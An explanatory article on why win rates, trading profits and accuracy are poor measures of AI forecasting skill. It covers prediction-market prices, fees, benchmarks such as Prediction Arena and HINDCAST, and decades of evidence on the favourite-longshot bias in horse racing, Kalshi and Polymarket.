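# Why win rates and profits mislead as measures of AI forecasting skill

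## What is forecasting skill, and how are AI forecasters tested?

Forecasting an event means saying how likely it is before anyone knows the outcome, as weather services and bookmakers routinely do. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tried it with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model gets a question about the near future, usually searches the news, and answers with a probability. Such questions appeal to researchers partly because the model cannot have memorised an outcome that has not happened yet.

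Many of the questions come from prediction markets, which are exchanges where people bet on events such as elections, football matches and inflation figures. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best known. AIs now trade on these markets too. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reported that the investing app Public would let customers use AI agents to trade on real-world events for them. A few months earlier, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeated a startup founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the claim and thought that the arrival of better-than-human forecasting would look like this. That may be right, but profits and win rates measure the results of bets, and it takes some work to infer forecasting skill from them.

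### Forecasts, and what it means to be good at them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The question must be precise enough that its answer can't be disputed later. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The forecaster makes the forecast as of 1 July, and a release from the Office for National Statistics on 13 August determines the outcome. Call the forecast p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The event also has a true probability, π, which nobody can observe. The event has only one outcome, and either result is compatible with a forecast of 0.70.

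A skilled forecaster provides information beyond how often an event usually happens. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster says 0.30 every morning, which matches the long-run frequency but gives the townspeople nothing they couldn't find in an almanac. A second forecaster says 0.80 on two mornings out of seven and 0.10 on the other five, and it rains on 80% of the 0.80 days and 10% of the 0.10 days. The second forecaster's probabilities also average 0.30, but they show which days are more likely to be wet.

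A forecaster has skill if it has information about events that a stated reference lacks and reports that information honestly. In the example, the reference is the base rate, the share of past days on which it rained. It could also be the average guess of a crowd or the price in a market. Meteorologists have long measured skill as the share of the base rate's error that a forecaster removes. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the idea to prediction markets. It takes the market's error on a set of questions and subtracts the forecaster's error on the same questions. The difference is the forecaster's edge over the market, so a program that merely copies the market price has an edge of exactly zero. The same program might look very good compared with the base rate, so whether a forecaster is skilled depends on the reference.

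The definition includes the word "honestly" because a forecaster can have information and misreport it. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.60 but announces 1, perhaps because bold forecasts attract attention, leaves a farmer or an insurer worse off than if it had announced 0.60. If a measure rewards exaggeration, people who use it to select or train AI systems will end up with systems that exaggerate.

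### The contract and its price

Tests of AI forecasters use the market as a reference more than any other, and the market's probability comes from the price of its contracts. Suppose a Yes contract on some event costs $0.60. If the event happens, the contract pays $1, a gain of 40 cents. If it doesn't, the contract pays nothing, a loss of 60 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 0.70 expects to receive 70 cents per contract on average, and so has a reason to buy. Someone who puts it at 0.50 has a reason to sell or, equivalently, to buy the No contract, which costs about $0.40 and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance, so the market price, q, is usually read as the market's probability.

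The economist Manski (2004) argued in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the price that balances buyers and sellers may not be a probability. He assumed that traders care only about average winnings and therefore stake all they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of $0.60, a trader with $100 can buy 167 Yes contracts or 250 No contracts. If everyone has $100, the two sides match only when Yes bettors outnumber No bettors three to two. A price of $0.60 then means that 60% of traders think the chance is above 0.60, but the average belief of all traders could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84.

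Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders are more cautious than this. Their basic model has traders who value money logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth w and forecast p then wants to hold

n = w(p − q) / (q(1 − q))

contracts, where a negative n means selling. At q = 0.60, a trader with $100 and a forecast of 0.70 wants to buy about 42 contracts, and one with $100 and a forecast of 0.50 wants to sell about 42, so they can deal. At 0.65 the buyer would want only 22 while the seller offered 66, and the price would fall back. The only price at which all the demands cancel is the average of the traders' beliefs, with richer traders counting for more. (Give the 0.70 trader $300 and the price moves to 0.65.) Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes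 to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average belief, and the larger gaps came near 0 and 1.

Manski's algebra is correct, but it assumes that traders bet everything on every disagreement, and traders who do that don't last long in a market. The price is therefore a reasonable estimate of traders' average belief. That average may still be far from π. It could be close if each trader has some private, noisy evidence and the noise cancels out in the average, which is more plausible for a presidential election than for an obscure contract with a handful of traders.

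On an actual exchange, a contract has one price for buyers and another for sellers. Both come from the order book, the list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the highest bid for a Yes contract is 71 cents and the lowest asking price is 74 cents. The 3-cent gap is called the bid-ask spread. A trader who buys immediately pays 74 cents, and would get back only 71 by selling right afterward. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take the midpoint as the market's probability, which here would be 0.725. A forecaster who says 0.73 disagrees slightly with that market but has no bet worth making, because Yes costs 74 cents and No costs 29, while the forecast values them at 73 and 27.

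Fees also raise the probability at which a buyer breaks even. In a schedule that Polymarket published ahead of changes due on 20 November 2026, only the trader who accepts an existing offer pays a fee. For a contract priced at q dollars, the fee is q(1 − q) times a rate that depends on the subject, such as 0.03 for sports, 0.05 for economics and zero for geopolitics. At the 0.05 rate, Polymarket's table lists a fee of $1.20 for 100 contracts bought at $0.60. The buyer therefore pays 61.2 cents per contract and breaks even on average only if the event has a 61.2% chance.

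### Stating probabilities and trading on them

In most tests, AI forecasters give probabilities that are scored when the events resolve. They place no bets. ForecastBench is a leading example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it combines questions generated from a template using data series such as share prices with questions from forecasting platforms and markets. ForecastBench compares the AIs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison with today's models relies on statistical extrapolation.

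The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a similar test called *FutureEval*, in which developers enter their own bots in a tournament that repeats every four months. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a season with 274 bots and ten professionals.

Tests that wait for events to happen are slow. A system that enters ForecastBench takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard. Wang and colleagues avoid the wait with a backtest. They asked AI models 287 questions as though it were still 1 July 2026, although the answers had since become known. In a backtest, answers can leak in through the model's training or through an old web page that carries a newer headline. To prevent this, they chose models whose pretraining data ended before July and had a separate AI reviewer check when the text on each web page became public.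 The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Training does not seem to have given the answers away, since without any search the best model did only slightly better than answering 0.5 to every question.

Whether a model sees the market price changes what a good score means. Wang and colleagues block prediction-market sites, so their models have to forecast without looking up the price. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), every model receives the latest contract prices along with the same set of news reports. A model that matches the market without seeing the price has found roughly what the bettors know, which is impressive but is not skill relative to the market. If the model has seen the price, it may simply have copied it.

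A forecast and a price are also comparable only if they come from the same moment, because a question that is very uncertain a week ahead can be nearly settled an hour before the end. Yang and colleagues further discard forecasts from the last three hours, when success depends mostly on who has the latest news.

The alternative is to let the AI trade and measure how its account performs. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026, adding Polymarket in February. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model received the current prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web and write notes to itself before buying, selling or doing nothing. It could put at most 15% of the account into one market. On Kalshi, all the models chose from the same 29 series of contracts, but on Polymarket they had to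 find their own. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by account value, counting each open position at the current bid. With the Kalshi order book above, a model that bought at 74 cents would immediately show a loss of 3 cents per contract.

Some tests measure both a model's probabilities and its betting results. Prophet Arena scores the probabilities and also calculates what a $1 bet on each market would have returned, with each bet placed on the side that looked like better value given the model's forecast. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tests four models on 104 matches, settles bets at real odds, and treats giving good probabilities and betting well as separate abilities.

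Zhang and colleagues think that profit is a more demanding test of forecasting, because the price already reflects what the crowd believes and a trader has to know better to make money. They argue that buying at $0.99 and winning proves almost nothing, while buying at $0.20 and winning means that the model was right where the crowd was wrong. They are partly right, because profit does measure a model against the market. But even when the crowd is exactly right, a $0.20 contract pays out one time in five. The University of Chicago, where Prophet Arena began, gives a similar example. o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance when the market price was $0.11, Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. The university presents this as a sign that the model could spot an edge, but if the market's 11% was correct, Toronto would still have won about one such match in nine.

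Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also object that, even after thousands of bets, an account balance reflects more than forecasting skill. It also depends on when the AI trades, how much it stakes and how much risk it will take. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) isolates the effect of these choices by keeping the forecaster fixed and changing only the rules for choosing and sizing bets. In its replay, on a modest sample, better rules improved the results with no change in the forecasts. A customer of Public presumably wants the profit whatever its source, but someone who wants to know whether the AI can forecast has to consider where the profit came from.

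Between them, the two ways of testing produce five measures:

- The win rate is the share of settled bets that paid out (Zhang and colleagues also count positions that a model closed early at a profit).
- Profit and loss is the money received minus the money paid, fees included.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened, so lower is better.
- The log score depends only on how much probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it becomes very bad when that probability was close to zero.
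- A calibration curve shows how often events happened when the forecaster said 70%, and likewise for every other percentage.

Win rate and profit require bets, while the Brier score, the log score and the calibration curve require only stated probabilities and outcomes. One way to compare these five measures would be to run a dozen AI forecasters whose exact skill is known in advance through both kinds of test, then check which measure ranks them correctly.

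## How can a forecaster win most of its bets without any skill?

A forecaster can win most of its bets by buying contracts that usually pay out. Suppose a program with no forecasting skill buys 100 contracts on 100 different events at $0.95 each, and the market is exactly right, so each event has a 95% chance of happening. The program spends $95 and about 95 of the contracts pay $1 each, so it wins about 95% of its bets and roughly breaks even.

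The general rule is short. A contract bought at price q earns x − q, where x is the outcome (1 or 0). On average x equals the true probability π, so the expected profit is π − q. A fair price is one where q = π. For N contracts,

expected win rate = (π₁ + π₂ + … + π_N) / N

expected profit = (π₁ − q₁) + (π₂ − q₂) + … + (π_N − q_N)

If every price is fair, the expected profit is zero and the expected win rate is the average price paid. A buyer of fair $0.95 contracts wins 95% of the time and a buyer of fair $0.05 contracts wins 5% of the time, but both break even on average. The same is true of No contracts at their own prices, and of bets on related events, because expected values add even when events aren't independent. So a bettor can set its expected win rate by choosing which prices to pay.

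A buyer of longshots might instead pay $0.10 per contract for events that really have a 15% chance. A hundred contracts cost $10, and about 15 of them pay out $1 each, a return of about 50%. This buyer loses about 85% of its bets but, unlike the first buyer, has information that the market price doesn't reflect.

Short records exaggerate the contrast. An unskilled program that makes 20 fair $0.95 bets has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of winning them all, for a profit of $1. It has a 38% chance of losing exactly once and breaking even, because one loss costs 95 cents, the same amount that 19 wins bring in. It has a 26% chance of losing money. The skilled longshot buyer, meanwhile, has a 20% chance of losing all of its first ten bets.

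Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that an AI betting aggressively on near-certain events may show a profit with no predictive edge. At fair prices, this is true only of short records, because the average profit is zero and losses eventually occur. The profit would last only if real markets underpriced the favourites.

### The break-even win rate

The break-even win rate is the win rate at which a bettor neither gains nor loses money. For bets of equal size held until the event resolves, it is the average price paid plus fees. On the Polymarket schedule described earlier, the fee on an economics contract raises the break-even rate from 95% to 95.2% at a price of $0.95, and from 10% to 10.45% at $0.10. The fee at $0.10 is under half a cent per contract, but it is 4.5% of the stake.

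An obvious repair is to subtract the average price paid from the win rate. Here are four bettors who each buy 100 contracts, with fees left out:

| Price paid | True probability | Expected win rate | Win rate minus price | Expected profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 0 points | $0 | 0% |
| $0.95 | 0.92 | 92% | −3 points | −$3 | −3.2% |
| $0.50 | 0.55 | 55% | +5 points | +$5 | +10% |
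| $0.10 | 0.15 | 15% | +5 points | +$5 | +50% |

The two bettors with the highest win rates make no money. The last two bettors have the same gap between win rate and price but very different returns, because return is profit divided by the cost of the contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) therefore distinguishes the gap from the return. In its example, if eight of 100 contracts bought at 8 cents pay out, the win rate matches the price. If nine pay out, the gap is one percentage point and the return is 12.5%. One extra winner among 100 contracts bought at 92 cents also produces a one-point gap, but a return of only 1.1%.

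Comparing the win rate with the average price can hide a loss when bets buy different numbers of contracts. Suppose someone puts $100 on a contract at $0.80 and $100 on another at $0.20, and only the first pays out. The bettor gets 125 of the first contract and 500 of the second, so they spend $200 and get back $125. Yet half the bets won at an average price of $0.50, which suggests the bettor broke even. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count contracts instead of bets. Of the 625 contracts, 20% paid out, against an average price of $0.32, and the gap of −12 points times 625 contracts gives the loss of $75.

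Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared prices paid with win rates for 367,615 purchases of Kalshi's two main contracts on the 2024 US presidential election, counting each purchase once regardless of size. People who made a single trade paid 43.8 cents on average and won 27.5% of the time. People with more than 5,000 trades paid 51.8 cents and won 50.8% of the time, almost as often as the price implied.

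Subtracting the price from the win rate corrects for the choice of contract but not for luck, which averages out only over many separate events. In Crane and Strumpf's results, traders with two to ten trades paid 48.9 cents and won 54.9% of the time. That six-point gap may not reflect skill, because all of these purchases depended on one election, and anyone who had bought Trump contracts won every time. Crane and Strumpf warn that the outcome can't separate skill from luck for groups that mostly bought one side. The same traders lost 9.6% of the money they traded across all of Kalshi's election markets. That figure includes fees, covers many more contracts and gives large bets more weight, so it doesn't contradict the first result, but neither is a good reason to call the group skilled.

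### Accuracy has the same fault

Many tests involve no betting and measure only the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, usually called accuracy. According to Yang and colleagues, several AI benchmarks, including FutureX, have the model predict an outcome and count how often it is right. They object that a future event is unlike a photograph, which either has a cat in it or doesn't.

Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 count the same toward accuracy. Suppose 100 events each have a 55% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 0.55 for every event and another who always says 0.95 will both get about 55 right. The first could not do better, but the second is far too confident, and someone who bought contracts at $0.70 on its advice would lose an average of about 15 cents on each.

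Accuracy can also miss real information. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 0.30 every morning is counted as always predicting a dry day, and is right 70% of the time. Suppose another forecaster divides the days into two equal groups, one with a 45% chance of rain and one with a 15% chance. That would be useful to a farmer, but accuracy is still 70% because all the forecasts are below 50%. Accuracy also misses the skill of the longshot buyer, since 0.10 and 0.15 both count as "no".

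Accuracy, like win rate, depends heavily on the questions. A perfect forecaster would get 55% on the 100 events above, while a mediocre one could get 95% on questions that are nearly settled. On many sets of questions, a forecaster can do well by always answering "no".

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed old Polymarket questions to language models that could read only Reddit posts from before a cutoff date. Of the 3,427 markets in their pool that had resolved to yes or no, 2,851 had resolved to no, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time without reading anything.

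Ye and colleagues therefore chose 216 markets with nearly equal numbers of each outcome, on which the same program would score 51%. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, scored 55.8% without the Reddit posts and 64.7% with them. The 64.7% score is evidence that the model found something useful, although on the original pool it would have been much worse than always saying "no".

But balancing also means that prices no longer match outcomes. Suppose a test keeps every market that ended in Yes and one in five of those that ended in No, which is roughly what it would take to balance the original pool. Of 100 Yes contracts fairly priced at $0.20, the test would keep all 20 winners but only 16 of the 80 losers, so the remaining contracts would pay out 56% of the time. Anyone who bought them would seem to have a large advantage over the market, and the win rate minus the price would be as misleading as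 the win rate alone.

According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, the artist and former Apple researcher Sterling Crispin built a bot that always bets No with real money, after noticing that nearly three quarters of Polymarket's markets resolve to No (73.3%, by Polymarket's own figure). Crispin called the bot Nothing Ever Happens and told followers not to expect profits, and it has lost money. If prices are fair, No contracts cost about 73 cents on average, so a bot that wins 73% of its bets only breaks even before fees and the bid-ask spread.

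### Prediction Arena

Prediction Arena, the trading test by Zhang and colleagues, recorded both win rates and profits. Its six main models were among the strongest available in early 2026, though newer ones have since replaced them. All six received the same instructions to act as an independent trader and make as much money as possible, either by holding a contract until the event resolved or by selling it once the price had moved. They were also told to estimate the expected profit after fees and to trade only if it was positive.

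The models traded with real money on Kalshi for 57 days, making 2,916 trades and holding 700 positions to settlement. They traded on Polymarket for only the last four weeks. Zhang and colleagues report two win rates. One is the share of settled positions that made money, and the other covers positions the models sold early.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi win rate, settled | Kalshi win rate, sold early | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate, settled | Polymarket trades |
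|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 18.9% | −0.09% | 10.5% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 31.5% | −1.85% | 71.4% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 20.9% | −0.42% | 43.5% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 24.4% | −2.68% | 33.3% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | 24.3% | −1.81% | 14.3% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 21.1% | 0.00% | none | 0 |

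Zhang and colleagues call the settled win rate "the cleanest ground truth of predictive accuracy", and conclude that being right at the start mattered most for returns. The Kalshi results give them some support. Apart from GLM-4.7, the models rank in the same order by settled win rate as by return. All six chose from the same list of contracts, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather, so they may have paid similar enough prices for their win rates to be comparable.

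GLM-4.7 lost the least money even though its settled win rate was only the fourth best. Its biggest gain on a settled position was $18.24 and its biggest loss was $367.80. That loss cancelled out at least 20 wins, but it counts as only one position in the win rate.

On Polymarket, where the models had to find their own markets, Grok 4.20 had by far the highest win rate, 71.4%, but ranked fourth in profit among the five models that traded. GLM-4.7 had the lowest win rate, 10.5%, but ranked first, almost breaking even. Grok 4.20 would have lost money at its win rate if it paid more than 71.4 cents per contract on average. GLM-4.7's win rate is about what a buyer of fairly priced 10-cent contracts should expect.

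The 71.4% win rate also rests on very few bets. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades on Polymarket, so it had at most 18 settled positions, and the only fractions that fit are 5 out of 7 and 10 out of 14. Seven flips of a fair coin produce at least five heads 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the result a sign of "highly selective, precision-oriented" trading, but so few positions are weak evidence for that.

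They also use the wrong baseline for an earlier run on Kalshi, in which Grok 4.20 made 10.9% in 23 days. They point out that its settled win rate of 55.2% was well above a random baseline of 50%, but 50% is the break-even rate only for contracts bought at 50 cents. In that run the model gained $63.89 on average when it was right and lost $3.23 when it was wrong, so it would have broken even by being right about 5% of the time (3.23 / (63.89 + 3.23) = 0.048). The run was much better than the comparison with 50% suggests, although the same model then lost 20% in the main test.

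By 6 February, before that later loss, Grok 4.20 had been right about the weather and financial markets for 17 days in a row, and its account was up 15.5%. Five days later it lost 9% in a few hours, when several related bets went wrong together. The 36% chance of winning 20 bets in a row assumes that the bets are independent. Bets that depend on the same weather tend to win or lose together, which makes both long streaks and sudden large losses more common.

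### Selling early

A win rate that includes early sales depends on when the bettor sells, even if every price is fair. Suppose a program buys a contract at $0.50 and sells it if the price reaches $0.55, and otherwise holds it until it is worthless. If the price is always fair and moves in small steps, the program breaks even on average, so its chance p of selling at a profit must satisfy 0.55p = 0.50, which makes p about 91%. On average, the program gains 5 cents ten times for every time it loses 50 cents.

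A program with the opposite rule sells if the price falls to $0.45 and otherwise holds until the contract pays $1, so it wins only 9% of the time. Both programs bought the same contract at the same fair price with the same lack of information.

Counting settled positions separately doesn't solve the problem. The first program sells all its winners early and holds only losers to settlement, so its win rate is 100% on early sales and 0% on settled positions. In Prediction Arena the models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions early, so their settled win rates cover only the positions that remained. The ranking also depends on which win rate is used. Grok 4.1 Fast is last on settled positions but ahead of both GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 on early sales.

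### Comparing Kalshi with Polymarket

Zhang and colleagues also stress that the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and only 1.1% on Polymarket. They date both averages to the same four weeks, 9 February to 9 March, so this is at least meant to be a like-for-like comparison. (Over the full 57 days on Kalshi the average loss was 24.0%.)

The 22.6% loss is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures, however. The six Kalshi accounts averaged about $8,620 on 14 February and $7,605 on 9 March, a fall of 12%. To have lost 22.6% since 9 February, the average account would have to have started at around $9,800 and lost another 12% in the first five days. Grok 4.20 did lose 9% in one session that week, but Claude Opus 4.5 never lost more than 2.6% in a day. The true four-week loss may well be smaller, but the models still lost far more on Kalshi than on Polymarket.

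That doesn't mean they forecast better on Polymarket. The returns are a share of the whole account, including money the model never bet, so a model that hardly trades will have a return near zero however good its forecasts are. Grok 4.1 Fast made no Polymarket trades, and its 0.00% return lowers the average loss from 1.4% to 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or got better prices there.

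Four newer models also traded for three days, with simulated money and orders that always went through. Claude Opus 4.6 won 33.3% of its settled Polymarket positions, the same share as Claude Opus 4.5 in the main test. But Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% in three days, while Opus 4.5 lost 2.68% in a month.

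## Do bets on favourites also make money?

Someone who buys favourites at fair prices wins most bets and breaks even. But since the 1940s, researchers have found that most betting markets overprice longshots and slightly underprice favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. A program that buys every favourite, without forecasting any event, may therefore show a small profit as well as a high win rate.

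### Horse races

The earliest evidence comes from American racetracks. Griffith, in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), compared the odds on horses in 1,386 races with how often those horses won. American tracks pool the money bet on a race, keep a percentage and share the rest among the people who backed the winner. If bettors stake $10,000 on a race, $1,000 of it on the winner, and the track keeps 13%, the winner's backers get $8.70 for each dollar they bet. A horse's share of the pool, 10% in this example, is equivalent to its market price.

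Griffith grouped the horses by their odds, corrected for the track's cut, and checked whether each group won as often as the odds implied. On average the odds were close to right. But horses with less than about a 16% chance won less often than the odds implied, and horses with a better chance won more often. Griffith then repeated the work on every race of August 1934, in case the much poorer bettors of the Depression behaved differently. The same pattern appeared, with the crossover at 18%.

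In 1977, the economist Mukhtar Ali found the same exaggeration of small chances in more than 20,000 races. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers 6.4 million horse starts, from every race in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, where a $1 stake wins at least $100, lost 61% on average. Bets at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 lost about 18%. Betting on horses at random lost 23%, and betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%.

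The racetrack favourites were the better bets, but betting on them still lost money because the track's cut was larger than the discount. Snowberg and Wolfers found no simple betting rule that made a profit. The curves they drew for older datasets, including Griffith's and Ali's, and for Australia and Britain had much the same shape. The few exceptions they mention are from Hong Kong and Japan.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

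Prediction markets take a smaller cut than racetracks do, so the discount on favourites is more likely to produce a profit. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, counting both the Yes and the No side of each trade. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average. Those above 50 cents made small gains, and above 70 cents the gains were statistically significant even after fees.

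Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the Yes contracts. It implies that a 5-cent contract was worth about 3.4 cents and a 95-cent contract about 96.5 cents, with price and value equal near 51 cents. Traders who accepted somebody else's offer lost 31% on the average contract. Traders who posted an offer and waited lost 10%, but made 2.6% on contracts costing 50 cents or more.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the event resolved. Longshots are purchases below 10 cents and favourites are purchases at 90 cents or more. The table shows two averages, one giving every yes-or-no question the same weight and the other giving every dollar the same weight.

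| Category | Longshots, per question | Longshots, per dollar | Favourites, per question | Favourites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% | −19.3% | +0.28% | +0.83% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |

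Politics and crypto show the classic bias under both methods, but sports, the category with the most questions, doesn't. The longshot figures are also much less certain than they look. Longshots lost money overall, but the 95% confidence interval for their return per dollar runs from −47% to +8%. If every event gets the same weight, so that an election with thirty candidates counts once instead of thirty times, longshots gain 4.1%. Longshots did worst in events with many questions and in events that attracted the most longshot money.

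The result for favourites is more robust. Bets on them returned between 0.28% and 0.83% across the three methods, and all three estimates are clearly above zero. Buyers spent $9.7 billion on favourites, 43% of all the money in the sample, and $274 million on longshots. A 0.83% return on $9.7 billion is about $80 million.

An individual trader's margin is thin, though. Under the Polymarket fee schedule described earlier, someone who accepts an offer for an economics contract at $0.95 pays a fee of 0.25% of the price. That would take nearly all of the 0.28% return and almost a third of the 0.83% return. Buyers who accepted sellers' offers for favourites lost 0.46% before fees when each question has equal weight, while buyers who posted their own offers gained 0.64%.

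### Why do longshots cost too much?

Economists have argued for decades about whether bettors love risk or misjudge small chances. A 100/1 horse that returns an average of 39 cents on the dollar wins about once in 260 races. Its backers may know this and be willing to pay for a small chance of a big prize, or they may be unable to tell one chance in 260 from one in 100. Either explanation can reproduce the returns on simple bets exactly, so data on those bets alone can't show which is right.

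Snowberg and Wolfers separated the two explanations, misjudgement and love of risk, by using exactas, which are bets on which horse will come first and which will come second. For example, simple bets on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 both lose about 18%. If the bias comes from misjudgement, bettors must be misjudging both horses to the same degree, so an exacta on the pair should lose about the same in either order. If bettors love risk, the exacta with the 9/1 horse winning should lose more, because it has longer odds and they would accept a worse return on it. Snowberg and Wolfers calculated the prices each theory implied for such combined bets, and the misjudgement theory came closer to the actual prices.

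The Kalshi data support the same conclusion. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of traders who disagree with each other and choose between accepting offers and posting them. When the traders' beliefs were right on average, the model implied that people who post offers would do best on cheap contracts, but on Kalshi they lost money on them. The model fitted the data once the researchers shifted the average belief about 9% of the way toward 0.5. With that shift, a 5% chance seems like 9%, which is a fairly modest mistake.

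Polymarket prices fit less neatly with the idea that people mainly misjudge tiny chances, which implies that the largest errors should be at the ends of the price range. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that prices were about six points too high for contracts around 35 to 40 cents and about seven points too low around 60 to 65 cents, but accurate to within about half a point below 10 cents. If that idea were right, it would also be odd for the error to disappear in sports.

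They also tested whether a love of risk explains the bias. Each month they identified the tenth of accounts that had leaned most heavily toward longshots over the previous six months. Those accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, so the taste for longshots persists. But they lost 22.0%, against 20.3% for everyone else. If devoted gamblers were causing the bias, they should have borne more than their share of the losses, but they did not.

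Ali explained the bias by disagreement among traders, which can produce it even when their beliefs are right on average. The explanation works like Manski's model of traders who stake everything on their beliefs. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.85, so that the average belief is exactly right. The price settles where it equals the share of traders who think the contract is worth more than its price, which here is about 0.65. The favourite is then about 5 cents too cheap, and the No contract, the longshot, is about 5 cents too expensive. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that more cautious traders would bring the price closer to 0.70, so disagreement may account for only part of the bias.

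Informed traders could also be responsible. If some people know the likely result, whoever trades with them is at a disadvantage, and casual longshot buyers may be losing to better-informed sellers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe couldn't observe what the sellers knew, but they found that the bias was strongest where there had already been the most trading. In the busiest quarter of their sample, longshots lost 28.7% and favourites gained 1.3%, while longshots in the other three quarters lost between 4% and 7%. This matches a model by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in which a lopsided pattern of bets is better evidence when it comes from many informed people, but the odds reflect only how the money is divided. Kalshi's bias also appears at every level of trading volume, so it's hard to argue that more trading will remove it.

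The remaining explanations concern costs. Suppose a Yes contract costs $0.05 but is worth $0.03. A trader can buy the No contract for $0.95 and earn 2.1% on average, but the 95 cents are tied up until the event resolves. If that is a year away, a savings account may pay more, and the longshot stays overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of InTrade, an older exchange, in which prices were biased long before closing but not near the end, as this explanation predicts. But the Kalshi contracts they studied all had ten days or less to run and were biased right up to the final trade. Over a week, lost interest would deter few people from earning 2%.

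In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, one dollar can back a whole set of contracts, so correcting an overpriced longshot ties up less cash. If tied-up cash explained the bias, longshots in those events should lose less than others. Instead they lost 25.8 cents per dollar bet, against 9.8 cents elsewhere. The two groups contain different events, so this doesn't prove that sharing the cash makes the bias worse. Fees don't explain much of the bias either, since it also appears in Polymarket's fee-free markets.

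Misjudgement is the best supported of these explanations, and disagreement probably adds to the bias. If that's right, the bias could shrink as traders learn about it. Bürgi and colleagues found some sign of this on Kalshi, where the bias was less than half as steep in early 2025 as in 2024, though it had also been small in 2022.

### Accurate prices and large losses

A biased market can still be very accurate overall. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a *PNAS* study of about a million questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and periods from hours to years. Events forecast at p% happened about p% of the time, but forecasts in some important areas were consistently too high or too low. The abstract of *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, adds that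 the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when information was scarce.

This is consistent with a 60% loss on cheap contracts because, as with the 8-cent contracts earlier, a small gap between price and true probability is a large share of a low price. A contract priced at 0.05 with a true probability of 0.03 is wrong by two percentage points, which would hardly show on a graph of prices against outcomes, but its buyer loses 40% on average. A contract priced at 0.95 with a true probability of 0.96 is wrong by one point, and its buyer gains about 1% on average. In 1949, Griffith concluded that the odds were right on average but consistently overrated longshots.

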